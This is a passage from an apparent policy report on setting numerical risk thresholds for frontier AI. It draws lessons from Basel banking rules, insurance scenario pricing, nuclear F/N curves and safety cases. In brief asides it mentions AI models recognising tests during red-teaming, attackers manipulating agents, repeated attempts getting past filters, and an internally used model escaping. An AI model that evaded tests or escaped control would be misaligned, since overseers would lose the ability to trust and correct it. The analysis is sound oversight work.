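Analysts can test parts of a risk model in experiments, for example by comparing its estimates with the results of an uplift study before adding those results to the model. They can also check the model's internal quality. In a sensitivity analysis, they change one input at a time to see which ones affect the result. Another check is whether the inputs keep the same ranking by importance when different experts supply the numbers.

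Experiments are stronger tests than internal checks because only experiments can prove an estimate wrong. Internal checks are particularly weak for a model that multiplies its inputs. A 10% error in any factor changes expected harm by 10%, so a sensitivity analysis mainly ranks the factors by how uncertain the experts say they are about each one. The experts in the cyber study varied widely in how well they judged their own uncertainty.

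Workshop participants also favoured using several risk models, built on different assumptions, over a single one. Agreement between the results would increase confidence, and the same safeguard might come out as most helpful in each model even if their totals differ. As with independently written aircraft software, though, agreement is weak evidence if the models share mistakes, and models that rely on the same few experts and benchmarks probably do. Participants wanted outside evaluators to challenge developers' models, and thought no organisation should audit a developer it also works for.

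Their most important conclusion for thresholds was that many current methods effectively give a lower bound on total risk, because an analyst can model only some of the ways an AI system might cause harm. A lower bound can show that a system exceeds a limit but can't show that it complies. If the limit is ten expected deaths a year and the modelled scenarios add up to eight, the system complies only if the unmodelled scenarios add no more than two.

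## Which lessons of banking regulation carry over to AI

Bank regulators once set capital requirements using models much like the AI risk models researchers are now building, but later abandoned them. The models covered operational risk, such as fraud and system failures. These losses resemble AI harm more closely than trading losses do. Most are small, a few are enormous, and no bank has seen enough of the enormous ones to know how often they happen.

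### Operational risk

The Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* allowed a bank to use its own model only if the bank showed that its figure met a standard comparable to the 99.9% quantile of losses over one year. The bank could choose the model but had to use four kinds of evidence: its own losses, losses at other banks, experts' scenarios, and indicators of its business conditions and internal controls. Five years of data on its own losses were enough, or three if the bank was new to the method. The loss categories included hacking damage and model errors, so the rules would have covered some of the harm that AI systems can now do to a bank.

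Analysts commonly used the loss distribution approach. They fitted one distribution to the number of losses in a year and another to the size of each loss, then simulated many years and took the 99.9% quantile of the yearly total. SaferAI's method for AI risk does not simulate the losses of individual years.

Suppose a bank has 20 losses a year of at least €100,000, so its five-year record contains 100 of them. The 99.9% quantile of its annual loss is then roughly the size that only one loss in 20,000 exceeds. If loss sizes follow a power law with an exponent of 1, that is €2 billion. But 100 losses only narrow the exponent to between about 0.8 and 1.2, which puts the quantile anywhere from about €400 million to €24 billion. Two competent analysts could therefore produce estimates that differ by a factor of ten from the same record.

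The Basel Committee acknowledged in its rules that estimates based mainly on loss data may be unreliable when the tail is heavy and the losses are few, and it let banks rely more on scenarios in such cases. Banks had to compare the scenarios with actual losses over time, but for a one-in-1,000-year loss that could take centuries. They also had to add up the figures for different kinds of loss unless they could justify their assumptions about correlation. Adding the figures can understate the total when losses have an infinite mean, even though it looks cautious.

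Banks' methods differed widely from the start. *AMA diversity surprises experts*, a 2006 trade-press report, found almost no consensus among firms. Ten years later, *Basel op risk modelling blow shifts focus to Pillar 2* reported that even a single bank's capital swung widely from quarter to quarter because of issues such as correlation, other banks' losses and the use of scenarios.

The Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed abolishing banks' own models of that risk. The Committee's review had found that the models' complexity and the wide range of modelling practices made banks' capital figures vary too much and eroded confidence in them. *Basel Consults on Overhaul of Operational Risk Management* (Schwartz, 2016) reports that the review also found some banks held too little capital under the existing framework. None of these findings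 was that losses had proved a particular model wrong, which a few years of data could seldom do. When nobody can check a model against outcomes, its results depend heavily on the modeller's choices. AI regulators should expect the same variation if they let each developer design its own model of catastrophic risk.

The Basel Committee (2016) wanted a replacement that balanced simplicity, comparability and sensitivity to risk. Its final rules, published in 2017, apply fixed percentages to a measure of the bank's income and then adjust the result for its average losses over the past ten years, though national regulators may switch the adjustment off. If the income measure is €10 billion, the charge before adjustment is €1.47 billion. If the bank's past losses are at the level where the adjustment leaves that charge unchanged, a single new loss of €5 billion raises it to about €2.6 billion.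 A similar formula for AI would have to start from something like training compute or the number of users, and its loss adjustment, like the one for banks, would respond only after a disaster.

The EU has removed internal models from its capital rules for operational risk (A&O Shearman, *EBA final report on amendments to ITS on internal model authorisations*, 2025). Many large banks still reused their models to estimate the extra capital that national supervisors can require of individual banks. *Op risk managers say models will survive phase-out of AMA* found that managers saw good reasons to keep investing in the models. The models' remaining role is close to the one Koessler and colleagues recommend for AI risk estimates, which is to inform decisions without determining them.

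The Basel Committee kept the 99.9% one-year standard for another model, which covers the risk that companies whose bonds or shares a bank trades will default. The Committee acknowledges that standard backtesting can't properly validate this model, so banks must rely more on stress tests, sensitivity analyses and scenarios that go beyond past events. But the rules give banks much less freedom than the operational risk rules did. A bank can't set any borrower's chance of default below 0.03%. It must estimate correlations from ten years of share prices or credit spreads, and rank its data sources so that it can't pick whichever gives the lowest figure.

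AI regulators could easily copy the minimum probability. For example, they might reject any claim that a safeguard fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, much as British nuclear guidelines limited how reliable a safety analysis could assume software to be. The other restrictions would be harder to copy because AI catastrophes, unlike company defaults, are too rare to supply enough data.

### Inputs with too little data

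The Basel Committee's market-risk rules keep risk factors with too little data out of a bank's expected shortfall model. A risk factor is a variable such as an interest rate or the price of a share. For a factor to pass the eligibility test, the bank must find either at least 24 real price observations a year, with at least four in every 90-day period, or 100 in the past 12 months. It can count only one observation per day. Actual transactions and firm quotes qualify, but valuations alone do not. The supervisor can still exclude a factor that passes if it finds the data unsuitable.

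If a factor fails, the bank removes it from the model and holds capital for it based on a stress scenario. The Basel Committee requires this scenario to be at least as prudent as a 97.5% ES calibrated to a period of stress. If the bank can't produce a scenario that its supervisor accepts, it must assume the maximum possible loss.

An AI regulator could apply a similar test to each input of a risk model. Recorded attacks and trials with volunteers would count as observations, but experts' guesses would not. Suppose a model assumes ten attempted attacks a year, a 1% chance that each succeeds, a 0.1% chance that a successful attack becomes a catastrophe, and a million deaths if it does. Expected harm is then 100 deaths a year. No observations support the 0.1%, so the regulator replaces it with a stress value. A stress value of 5% raises expected harm to 5,000 deaths a year, and the maximum of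 100% raises it to 100,000.

This would prevent a developer from passing because of an optimistic guess. But the regulator would have no equivalent of the stressed market year that banks use to set their scenarios, so choosing 5% over 1% or 20% would be a policy decision. The maximum would often amount to a ban. The observations would also expire quickly, because a new AI model may make last year's trials irrelevant. Banks must keep finding recent prices too, but for the same risk factor.

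### Checking a model before losses occur

The attribution test compares two valuations of the same trading positions. Banks often use a simplified valuation in their risk models and a fuller one for their daily accounts. Each day, the bank calculates the desk's gain or loss under each valuation, using the actual changes in the market. The Basel Committee's test then compares the two sets of results over 250 days, using a rank correlation, which measures how similarly the two valuations rank the days from worst to best, and the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.

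| Result for the desk | Rank correlation | Largest gap | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Above 0.80 | Below 0.09 | Bank may use its model |
| Amber | Neither green nor red | Neither green nor red | Capital surcharge |
| Red | Below 0.70, or the gap is too large | Above 0.12, or the correlation is too low | Standard formula |

This test is useful for AI because it can reject a bad risk model after a year of ordinary days, without any disasters. A developer might use an automated grader to judge how much an AI model's answers would help an attacker. Specialists could assess 250 of those answers by hand, and the regulator could check whether the two methods ranked them similarly. If they didn't, the developer would have to stop using the automated grader in its risk estimate.

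However, the specialists' assessment would be another estimate, while a bank's fuller valuation is the one in its accounts. The banking test also checks only part of the model. Both valuations use the market changes that actually happened, so a bank that badly underestimates how often large changes occur can still pass. Similarly, an AI developer could grade every answer correctly and still be wrong about how many attackers would ask for help.

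### Falling back on a standard formula

A trading desk that fails the attribution test moves to the standard formula, just as one with too many exceptions does. It can't return to the bank's own model until it is in the green zone and has met the limits on exceptions for 12 months. The rules of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the Basel Committee, also forbid banks from leaving a desk out of their model just because the formula gives a lower capital requirement. If banks could choose desk by desk, each would use whichever method required less capital.

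Banks also lower their capital requirements by choosing favourable assumptions in their models. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) describes the Basel Committee's response, which includes a floor on the results. Capital requirements depend on a bank's total risk-weighted assets, and the bank's own models can't reduce that figure below 72.5% of what the standard methods give.

For AI, the fallback could be pessimistic assumptions that the regulator publishes in advance, such as that all safeguards fail and that attackers get as much help as the best uplift study found. A developer whose risk model failed a test would have to use these assumptions until it produced a better model. But nobody has a standard formula for catastrophic AI harm that is good enough to fall back on. A floor as high as 72.5% would also make little sense when credible estimates differ by factors of ten or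 100, because the developer's own evidence would then have almost no influence. A floor at a tenth or a hundredth of the standard figure would be more reasonable, though it would catch only the most extreme understatements.

### Penalties that rise with errors

An AI regulator could also copy the multiplier that raises a bank's capital requirement after too many exceptions. A developer would forecast how often users would get past its safeguards in the month after a release. If it forecast 100 successes and users succeeded 1,000 times, it would have to multiply the failure rate in its risk model by ten. The correction would need to be this large because AI risk estimates can be wrong by far more than the banking multiplier was designed to handle.

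Banks can't easily hide an exception, but a developer learns of a successful attack on its safeguards only if it looks. Penalizing each discovery would therefore encourage it to look less. To counter this, an AI regulator could adapt the Basel Committee's rule that missing data count as an exception, and treat a week without monitoring as a week of failures. It could also count attacks found by outsiders more heavily than those the developer reported itself.

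### JPMorgan's new model

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, the unit that invested the bank's surplus deposits, exceeded its own VaR limit and the bank's overall limit for several days in January 2012. At the end of the month, the unit adopted a new VaR model, which cut its reported VaR from $132 million to $66 million overnight. The bank's own inquiry found that the new model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which probably halved the estimated volatility. The bank returned to the old model in May. The unit eventually lost at least $6.2 billion on its credit derivatives, according to a 2013 US Senate subcommittee report.

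Switching to ES would not have prevented this, because an error that halves volatility roughly halves ES as well. The attribution test could have missed it too, since it doesn't check how volatile the bank expects markets to be. A backtest might have found the error, but not necessarily in time. E-backtesting typically needs 46 to 100 trading days to detect an error of this size. Here that would have meant sometime between early April and late June, and by late June the unit had lost billions.

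The bank was over its VaR limit, so it had much less incentive to question a model that halved its VaR than one that doubled it. AI developers will face the same temptation to accept a lower estimate when an AI model is ready for release and its estimated risk is slightly too high. A regulator could require them to report results from both the old and new estimation methods for a year, and to keep using the higher figure until an outsider had approved the change.

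The same precaution could cover changes to the limits. Mehta notes that when Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in 2026, it replaced earlier commitments to pause with safety roadmaps and risk reports. This shows that a company can revise a limit it set for itself, although the change isn't comparable to a spreadsheet error because Anthropic made it openly.

### What carries over to AI agents

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* assesses which of banks' methods for managing model risk work for AI agents. The table gives the main results.

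| Banking practice | Counterpart for AI agents | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of models | Register of agents, ranked by autonomy, reversibility and reach | Yes |
| Separate teams for building, risk control and audit | The same separation | Yes |
| Independent challenge of models | Red-teaming, in which testers attack the agent | Partly |
| Ongoing monitoring | Monitoring of agents and of changes to the underlying model | Partly |
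| Expected loss as a product of three factors | Expected harm as a product of three factors | In structure only |
| Diversification | Running many agents | Not if they share a model |
| Capital | Safeguards | No |

Red-teaming only partly serves as independent challenge because attackers adapt to whatever the testers find and an AI model may recognise that it is being tested, problems that have no equivalent in banking.

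For a loan, expected loss is the chance that the borrower defaults, times the share of the debt that the bank then loses, times the amount owed. Nagaraj and Lee replace these with the chance that an agent takes a harmful action, the severity of the harm, and how far it reaches. If the chance of a harmful action is h at each of T steps, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − h)<sup>T</sup>.

In the simulation, an attack raises this chance for financial harm from about 5% to 91% per session. It also raises the unrecoverable share of the damage from 15% to 75% and multiplies the damage's reach by 2.5. Together, these changes raise the product of the three factors about 240-fold.

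An analyst who averages each factor separately and multiplies the averages misses this connection. In the simulation, that method gives an expected loss of $838 per session, less than half the true $1,775. The error is worse in the tail, where the 3% of sessions that attackers manipulate make up 98% of the worst 1%. These figures are illustrative, but deliberate attacks would produce the same pattern in many systems. An AI risk model should therefore estimate harm separately for attacked and ordinary use before combining the estimates.

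Agents that share an underlying model can also fail together, which is why the simulated fleet on one model needed about five times as much cover as the independent fleet. Banks have a similar problem when many borrowers default in the same recession, so they include a common factor in their credit models. That technique carries over well, although an AI analyst would have no equivalent record of past joint failures from which to estimate the factor's strength.

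Nagaraj and Lee give three reasons why capital has no counterpart in AI. First, bank losses are all measured in money, while an agent can do several kinds of harm that have no common unit. Second, a dollar of capital can cover any loss, but safeguards are specialised, so a company can't use spare human reviewers to restore a deleted database. Third, capital can replace lost money, but nothing can recall leaked data.

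The last reason is the most important for catastrophic risk. A regulator can set a separate threshold for deaths and require several safeguards without treating them as interchangeable. But no reserve can bring victims back, so while a bank that runs a larger risk can remain acceptably safe by holding more capital, an AI developer has to reduce the risk itself.

### Does only prevention work?

From this, Nagaraj and Lee draw a stronger conclusion. They argue that nothing can substitute for prevention against irreversible harm, by which they mean making the harmful action impossible. They prove it for their simulated agent, whose irreversible actions are large money transfers. If each such transfer costs at least θ and occurs in a share p of sessions, with p no more than 1−α, then

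ES<sub>α</sub> ≥ θ × p / (1−α).

With θ at $50,000, p at about 0.59% and α at 99%, the ES is at least about $30,000 per session. In the simulation it is about $148,000, because most of these transfers are larger than the minimum. Both figures exceed the company's limit of $2,500, so no amount of review or reversibility is enough to meet it.

The proof rests on the assumption that review can't stop an irreversible transfer and that the controls on reversibility and reach can't reduce its size. The conclusion then follows almost immediately, since controls that don't affect a loss can't lower it. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that if review stops a share q of the transfers, the bound shrinks by the factor 1−q and review can partly replace prevention.

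Review would have to stop 98.3% of the transfers to bring the 99% ES down to the $2,500 limit, provided the agent caused no other losses. The transfers occur in less than 1% of sessions, so their 99% ES falls in proportion to their number. Stopping 90% of them would leave an ES of about $14,800, still six times the limit. The paper's own solution relies on prevention that is 99.1% effective. A control therefore doesn't have to be preventive to meet the limit, but it must almost never fail.

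The distinction between prevention and review also depends partly on labels. Nagaraj and Lee count it as prevention if a company sends irreversible actions through a separate channel with its own authorisation. Requiring a person to approve every large transfer would then be prevention, while having a person check a selection of transfers before they go out would be review. The important facts about either check are whether it happens before the harm and how often it fails.

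Their conclusion is still a good working rule for AI misuse, because attackers can try again. Even if a filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, assuming the attempts are independent. Repeating a request doesn't make a model more helpful if it lacks the dangerous knowledge.

The rule is weaker for harms that unfold over time. Each death in a pandemic is irreversible, but early detection, vaccines and isolation can greatly reduce the total after an outbreak begins. An analyst who assumed that only prevention mattered would give these measures no credit. That assumption would be much closer to the truth for a runaway AI system that nobody could stop.

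### Capital for AI developers

Some people would still like AI developers to hold capital, in a reserve that grew with the risk of their models. For example, a company could set aside a larger share of revenue for models whose reasoning outsiders can't verify. The reserve would cost the company money from the first day, whereas lawsuits and fines come only after harm, so shareholders would have a reason to want safer models. A charge can discourage a risk even when no amount of money could compensate for the harm, so the proposal withstands the objection that money can't undo deaths.

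The strength of the incentive would depend on the risk measure. In the three-outcome example, with a one in 1,000 chance of a million deaths, suppose the regulator values each death at $10 million, somewhat less than US agencies do. A reserve based on expected harm would be about $10 billion, which the largest technology companies could afford. One based on the 99% VaR would be only $1 billion. One based on the 99% ES would be about $1 trillion, and one large enough to cover the catastrophe would be $10 trillion. No AI company could hold either of the last two amounts, so requiring either would in practice be a ban.

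Revenue is a poor base for such a reserve because a developer may use its most capable model internally for months before selling access to it. During that time the model would earn nothing and require no reserve, even though it could already escape or help an insider. The regulator would also have to trust someone's estimate of the risk, and the developer would have an incentive to keep that estimate low because a higher one would require more capital.

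### Oversight of the whole industry

Mehta avoids part of this problem by using "buffer" to mean safeguards instead of money. The proposal focuses on AI systems that developers use internally. Systems with higher risk scores would need stricter isolation, fewer tools, slower deployment or more independent audits. A government clearinghouse would also collect reports of dangerous capabilities and security breaches from all developers and pass them to specialists who could respond.

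The proposal is macroprudential, meaning it addresses risks to the whole industry as well as to single firms. It adapts several post-2008 banking reforms, including stricter rules for the most important institutions, plans for shutting a failing one down safely, and requirements that tighten during a boom, which for AI would be a period of rapid progress in capabilities. The clearinghouse could detect when the same attack worked against models from two companies, which neither company would see alone. That information matters for tail risk because shared flaws make the industry's worst year worse.

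Mehta's main score, Effective Compute-at-Risk, is less useful for a risk threshold. It is the product

C × A × R,

where C is the model's effective training compute, A its autonomy and R its reach. Despite the name, it contains no probability and no amount of harm, so it isn't a version of VaR. A and R run from zero to one and are relative to the most autonomous and most widely used systems of the day. If a model's autonomy stays the same while the leading system becomes twice as autonomous, A falls by half and so does the model's score, although it is as dangerous as before. Mehta presents this re-anchoring as an advantage, and it does help to rank models at a given moment. But a fixed limit on the score would allow more and more autonomy as the industry advanced.

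Mehta acknowledges that the comparison with banking has limits. Auditors can check a bank's balance sheet, but there are no accounts for AI capability. Markets don't continually reprice a developer's risk, and no central bank can step in if the buffers fail. Mehta also accepts that ratios and tiers might import only "the appearance of rigour" and give false assurance, and proposes testing and correcting the scores in pilot exercises before anyone relies on them. The history of the operational risk models suggests that false assurance is a real danger.

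### Pricing imaginary disasters

Insurers have experience with rare attacks by people who adapt to defences. Carpenter (2026) points out in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

This would work like the stress scenarios for risk factors with too few prices. If every insurer priced the same scenario, such as an AI-assisted attack that shut down a regional power grid for two weeks, the regulator could compare their estimates. Regulators could not do this with the operational risk models, because each bank chose its own scenarios and methods. A wide spread of estimates would show how uncertain the damage was. The exercise might also show that many insurers would have to pay for the same event at once.

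Insurers would be best at estimating insured property and business losses. They would be less useful for estimating deaths, uninsured damage or losses from a disaster large enough to bankrupt them. Their estimates might also be too low if they excluded AI-related damage from their policies, because they wouldn't have to pay for it.

A priced scenario also gives the size of a loss but not its probability, so it can't produce a VaR or an ES by itself. But a regulator can use it to work out how unlikely the loss must be to meet a limit. If insurers put the damage from the power-grid attack at $50 billion, and the regulator allows $10 million a year in expected harm from it, the yearly chance of the attack must not exceed one in 5,000. A 99% ES limit of $1 billion implies the same maximum. The developer would have to show that its model kept the chance within that maximum.

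## Writing a risk measure into a threshold or a safety case

A limit on expected harm or ES is not enforceable unless the clause also specifies which harms count, over what period, and against what baseline. If a law said only that no AI model may add more than ten expected deaths a year, a developer could make those choices itself.

### What the clause has to fix

| Element | Possible wording | What a developer could do without it |
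|---|---|---|
| Unit of harm | Deaths in incidents that kill more than 50 people | Report only the kind of harm its model seldom does |
| Horizon | Deaths from use in the 12 months after release, whenever they occur | Leave out attacks that take years to prepare |
| Measure and level | 99% ES, with the formula | Pick a level at which the figure is zero |
| Baseline | The tools available at the end of a fixed year | Treat a rival's model as part of the background |
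| Scope | All routes to harm, anywhere in the world | Divide one risk among several limits |
| Uncertainty | The average of a panel's probabilities | Rely on the most optimistic expert |

Koessler and colleagues suggest that a 12-month horizon would suit companies' yearly planning, but note that developing a biological weapon may take several years, so the harm could occur after the horizon ends. The wording in the table covers this later harm by limiting the period of use instead of the period of harm. However, this means a regulator can't finish counting a model's harm when the year ends.

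The right number also depends on how many hazards the limit covers. American regulators used to limit the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million for each of three hazards: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016 they replaced these limits with a single one of 100 in a million for all three combined. The total hardly changed, but a launch with almost no toxic gas could now carry more risk from debris. A legislature that copied a limit from another industry without checking how many hazards it covered could easily end up with one several times too strict or too lax.

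A clause about marginal risk needs a rule for deciding which harms the model caused. The usual legal test is whether the harm would have occurred without the model. Koessler and colleagues add that a threshold could cover only direct effects, so that a user's cyberattack would count but harm to workers who lost their jobs to AI would not. They also want the increase in risk stated in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would be far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

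The baseline is probably the easiest element to abuse. Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same month, and either model alone would raise the yearly chance of a disaster from zero to 1%. Each company can argue that, given the other's release, its own model adds nothing. A baseline with a fixed date prevents this. The comparison by Anterola and colleagues shows that OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical weapons already has one, since it measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. With such a baseline, both companies would report 1%. A regulator who added the two figures would get twice the real risk, but overestimating the risk is safer than reporting none.

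### When experts disagree about the probability

Suppose half of an expert panel puts the yearly chance of a disaster at 1 in 100, and the other half puts it at 1 in 100,000. The ordinary average is about 1 in 200. The geometric mean, which is the square root of the product of the two estimates, is about 1 in 3,200. If the limit is 1 in 1,000, the model fails under the ordinary average and passes under the geometric mean.

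The ordinary average is right if each half of the panel is equally likely to be correct. The chance of a disaster in the coming year is then half of 1 in 100 plus half of 1 in 100,000. The optimists' estimate adds almost nothing to this total, which would barely change if they said 1 in 10 million instead. The same change would lower the geometric mean to about 1 in 32,000, and a single estimate of zero would make it zero.

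The geometric mean has a worse flaw than the ordinary average because one optimist can drive it to zero, which is a particular concern if the developer picks the panel. The best argument for the geometric mean is that it stops one alarmist from dominating the result. If one expert in ten puts the risk at 1 in 10, the ordinary average is at least 1 in 100 whatever the other nine think. A regulator can deal with that problem by choosing the panel carefully or giving some members less weight.

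The clause must also specify whether analysts average the probabilities before or after they apply the risk measure. Suppose a disaster would kill a million people, and pessimists put its chance at 1% while optimists put it at 0.001%. At the 99.9% level, the pessimists' ES is a million deaths and the optimists' is 10,000, which average 505,000. But if analysts average the probabilities first, the chance of disaster is about 0.5%, so the worst 0.1% of outcomes are all disasters and the ES is a million. At the 99% level, both methods give 500,500.

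Averaging the panel's probabilities before calculating ES never gives a lower result than calculating ES for each half of the panel and averaging the two. In Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, averaging first makes both halves share one trial amount c, when each might reach a lower minimum with its own. Averaging first is also more sensible, because a regulator who cares about the worst outcomes should include the possibility that the pessimists are right.

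For horizons longer than a year, analysts should work out each group's probability for the whole period and then average them. Over a century, the pessimists' figure implies a 63% chance of at least one disaster and the optimists' implies 0.1%, which average 32%. Compounding the average annual chance of 1 in 200 over 100 years gives 39%, which is too high because it ignores that each year without a disaster would be evidence for the optimists' figure.

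### Five forms of limit

The table applies several possible limits to four systems, each with an expected harm of ten deaths a year. It includes two versions of the frequency-severity curve, which sets a maximum probability for every size of accident.

| Limit for one year | 20 deaths, chance 1 in 2 | 1,000 deaths, chance 1 in 100 | 10,000 deaths, chance 1 in 1,000 | 10 million deaths, chance 1 in a million |
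|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm of at most 10 deaths | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Chance of more than 50 deaths at most 1 in 1,000 | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Chance of x or more deaths at most 10/x | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Chance of x or more deaths at most 200/x² | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 99% ES of at most 500 deaths | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| No possible outcome above a million deaths, and expected harm of at most 10 | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

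A great advantage of expected harm is that a regulator can sum it exactly over models, companies and kinds of attack without knowing whether their failures are related. Koessler and colleagues note that a common unit for different risks also lets a company spend its safety budget consistently. The main objection shows in the first row, where the limit treats all four systems alike. Anterola and colleagues cite Koessler and colleagues as recommending expected harm for misuse risks, but the earlier paper only lists it as one possible form. It adds that when lives are at stake, regulators more often use several pairs of probability and severity.

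A cap on exceedance probability would require the smallest change to American law, which already specifies a severity level. Analysts would have to estimate only how often incidents exceed that level, not by how much. But under the cap in the table, the system that might kill 1,000 people fails and the one that might kill ten million passes. A single cap is therefore a poor rule for catastrophes unless something else limits their size.

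Regulators of industrial hazards often avoid this weakness with a frequency-severity curve (F/N curve). Each point on the curve is an exceedance limit, and therefore a VaR limit at its own level. The slope reflects how much the regulator dislikes large accidents. Under the 10/x curve, an accident ten times as large must be ten times as rare, so all four systems lie exactly on the curve. Under the 200/x² curve, it must be 100 times as rare. The 1,000-death system then exceeds the permitted probability 50-fold and the ten-million-death system 500,000-fold, although both exceed the ES limit by the same factor of two.

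Dutch nuclear regulators use the steeper slope. They allow a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 for an accident that kills ten people, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths, and 1 in a billion for 1,000. If an AI regulator extended this line to a million deaths, the limit would be one in a quadrillion, which no evidence could support. The regulator could flatten the curve beyond some size, but would then give up the extra caution for the worst accidents. Regulators also don't agree on a curve. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of a 1,000-death accident ranges from one in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to one in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

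The best argument for an ES limit is that it accounts for the size of the worst losses and still lets a regulator divide a total budget among developers. But when harm is rare, a limit of 500 deaths on the 99% ES is equivalent to a limit of five expected deaths a year, which would be easier to understand if written into law that way. An ES limit does more than a limit on expected deaths when harm is frequent, as in the first column, or when the limit covers a whole industry.

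The last row combines a prohibition with a limit on average harm. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for the remaining risks. For example, a nuclear rule can require a reactor to shut down safely even if any one component of its safety system fails, however unlikely that failure is. Such a requirement is attractive for AI because nobody has to estimate a tiny probability.

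Engineers can guarantee the behaviour of a reactor because they designed its parts, but a frontier model's behaviour emerges from training that nobody fully understands. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research on AI systems whose safety developers can prove. Until such systems exist, requiring proof would amount to a ban, as would a limit on the worst case. Some people would welcome a ban, but a legislature should make that decision openly. A regulator could still set firm requirements for the things around a model that people did design, such as forbidding any connection between a model and equipment that makes DNA. An inspector can check compliance with that rule, but it reduces the risk by an unknown amount, so it can only supplement a numerical limit.

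### Expected harm from cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues use expected harm to work out how widely a developer could release a model that is good at hacking. They calculate the marginal harm for each route of attack from the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage per success, add up the routes, and multiply the total by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 if anyone can pay to use the model over the internet, higher if anyone can download it, and lower if the developer restricts access.

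The paper divides its $500 billion baseline for yearly cybercrime damage among ten routes, from simple phishing to attacks on a whole country. The calculation considers Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, which completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts. For ransomware attacks on large companies, the paper assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI and another 5,000 with it. If 60% of the extra attempts succeed and each success costs $4 million, the added harm is $12 billion.

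With public access, all ten routes together would cause an estimated $67.9 billion of harm a year. To keep the harm below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut effective access to about 1.5% (1/67.9) of public access. That share would be 7.4% if the baseline were $100 billion and 0.74% if it were $1 trillion, the ends of the estimate's 90% interval. By the paper's estimates, safety filters would reduce the harm only to $39.3 billion, while limiting access to vetted customers would reduce it to about $0.3 billion.

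Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that most of these inputs, including the effect of vetting, are their own assumptions; the baseline total is not. They describe the 1.5% as a target for auditors to test, not as evidence that any company's vetting achieves it. They also leave out AI's benefits to defenders. They expect defensive AI to help most against phishing and other low-skill attacks, which cause about 73% of the harm. Even if it prevented all of that harm, about $18 billion would remain.

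The calculation probably also leaves out some harm, because it counts only extra attempts and so assumes that existing gangs gain nothing from the model. If the success rate of the original 50,000 ransomware attempts also rose from 50% to 60%, the added harm on that route would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion.

The paper's harm estimate is also hard to reconcile with its proposed capability threshold. Under that threshold, a model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the simulated attack at all. Yet the same calculation gives $49.9 billion in added harm for a model that never completes it, because low-skill attackers would still benefit. A developer could therefore stay below the capability threshold while exceeding the $1 billion figure roughly 50-fold. Anterola and colleagues say their threshold doesn't rest on the dollar estimates, but in Koessler and colleagues'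 procedure, a risk model is meant to help decide where to set the capability threshold.

Anterola and colleagues' most important caveat is that the $1 billion figure in California's law counts damage from a single incident, while the $67.9 billion is a yearly total made up mostly of small attacks. They use the legal figure only as a rough reference point.

Their inputs do allow a crude version of the comparison that the law implies. Only two of the ten routes, attacks on critical infrastructure and attacks on a whole country, have an average loss above $1 billion. On those two routes, the model adds about one successful attack every 380 years. So the model's expected yearly harm is 68 times a $1 billion limit, but its yearly chance of causing a billion-dollar incident might be below a 1% limit. The second result may not hold, because the paper's figures also imply about one extra supply-chain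 attack every three years, with an average loss of $500 million. If one in ten of those cost more than $1 billion, the yearly chance would be nearly 4%.

### Numerical claims in a safety case

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, describe the aim as showing that AI systems are "unlikely to cause a catastrophe". A threshold clause replaces "unlikely" with a number. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. A complete threshold clause would provide the objective and part of the scope.

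Most safety cases for advanced AI so far contain no such number. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) found that the vast majority of the analyses are qualitative. They criticise one example that claims a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack and cites evidence without explaining how it supports the claim. A numerical claim makes such gaps easier to spot. If testers tried 300 attacks and all failed, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than 1% of similar attacks would succeed, which does not show that there is no risk.

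The developer can treat the limit in the top claim as a budget. If the limit is a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, or 10 in 100,000, the developer might allot 3 in 100,000 to biological attacks, 3 to cyberattacks and 2 to a model's escape, leaving 2 for risks nobody has modelled. The total stays within the limit even if the risks are related. Each share needs its own argument, and its figure has to come from a risk model, because a safety case doesn't estimate likelihood by itself. Touzet and colleagues therefore want risk models to feed into safety cases and not be replaced by them.

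The share for unmodelled risks is the hardest to defend, and developers tend to leave it out. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer give the example of Anthropic's March 2025 framework, which made no commitments about highly persuasive models because the company did not yet understand that ability well enough. They argue that a well-supported claim that the risk was below some percentage would justify omitting it, but a lack of understanding does not.

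Doubt about the safety case itself also counts toward the risk limit. Suppose the developer is 99% sure that its safety case is sound, and the yearly risk would be 1 in 100 if it weren't. The 1% of doubt contributes a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000, which is the whole limit.

A clause that requires a confidence level can allow a system whose average risk is well above the limit. Suppose the law requires 95% confidence that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000. An assessor who gives a 96% chance that the risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 4% chance that it is 1 in 100 would approve the system. But the average risk is about 1 in 2,400, four times the limit. A confidence level is a quantile of the assessor's beliefs, so like VaR it ignores how bad the other 4% of cases are. A safer clause would limit the average probability and require the confidence level only as additional information.

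### As low as reasonably practicable

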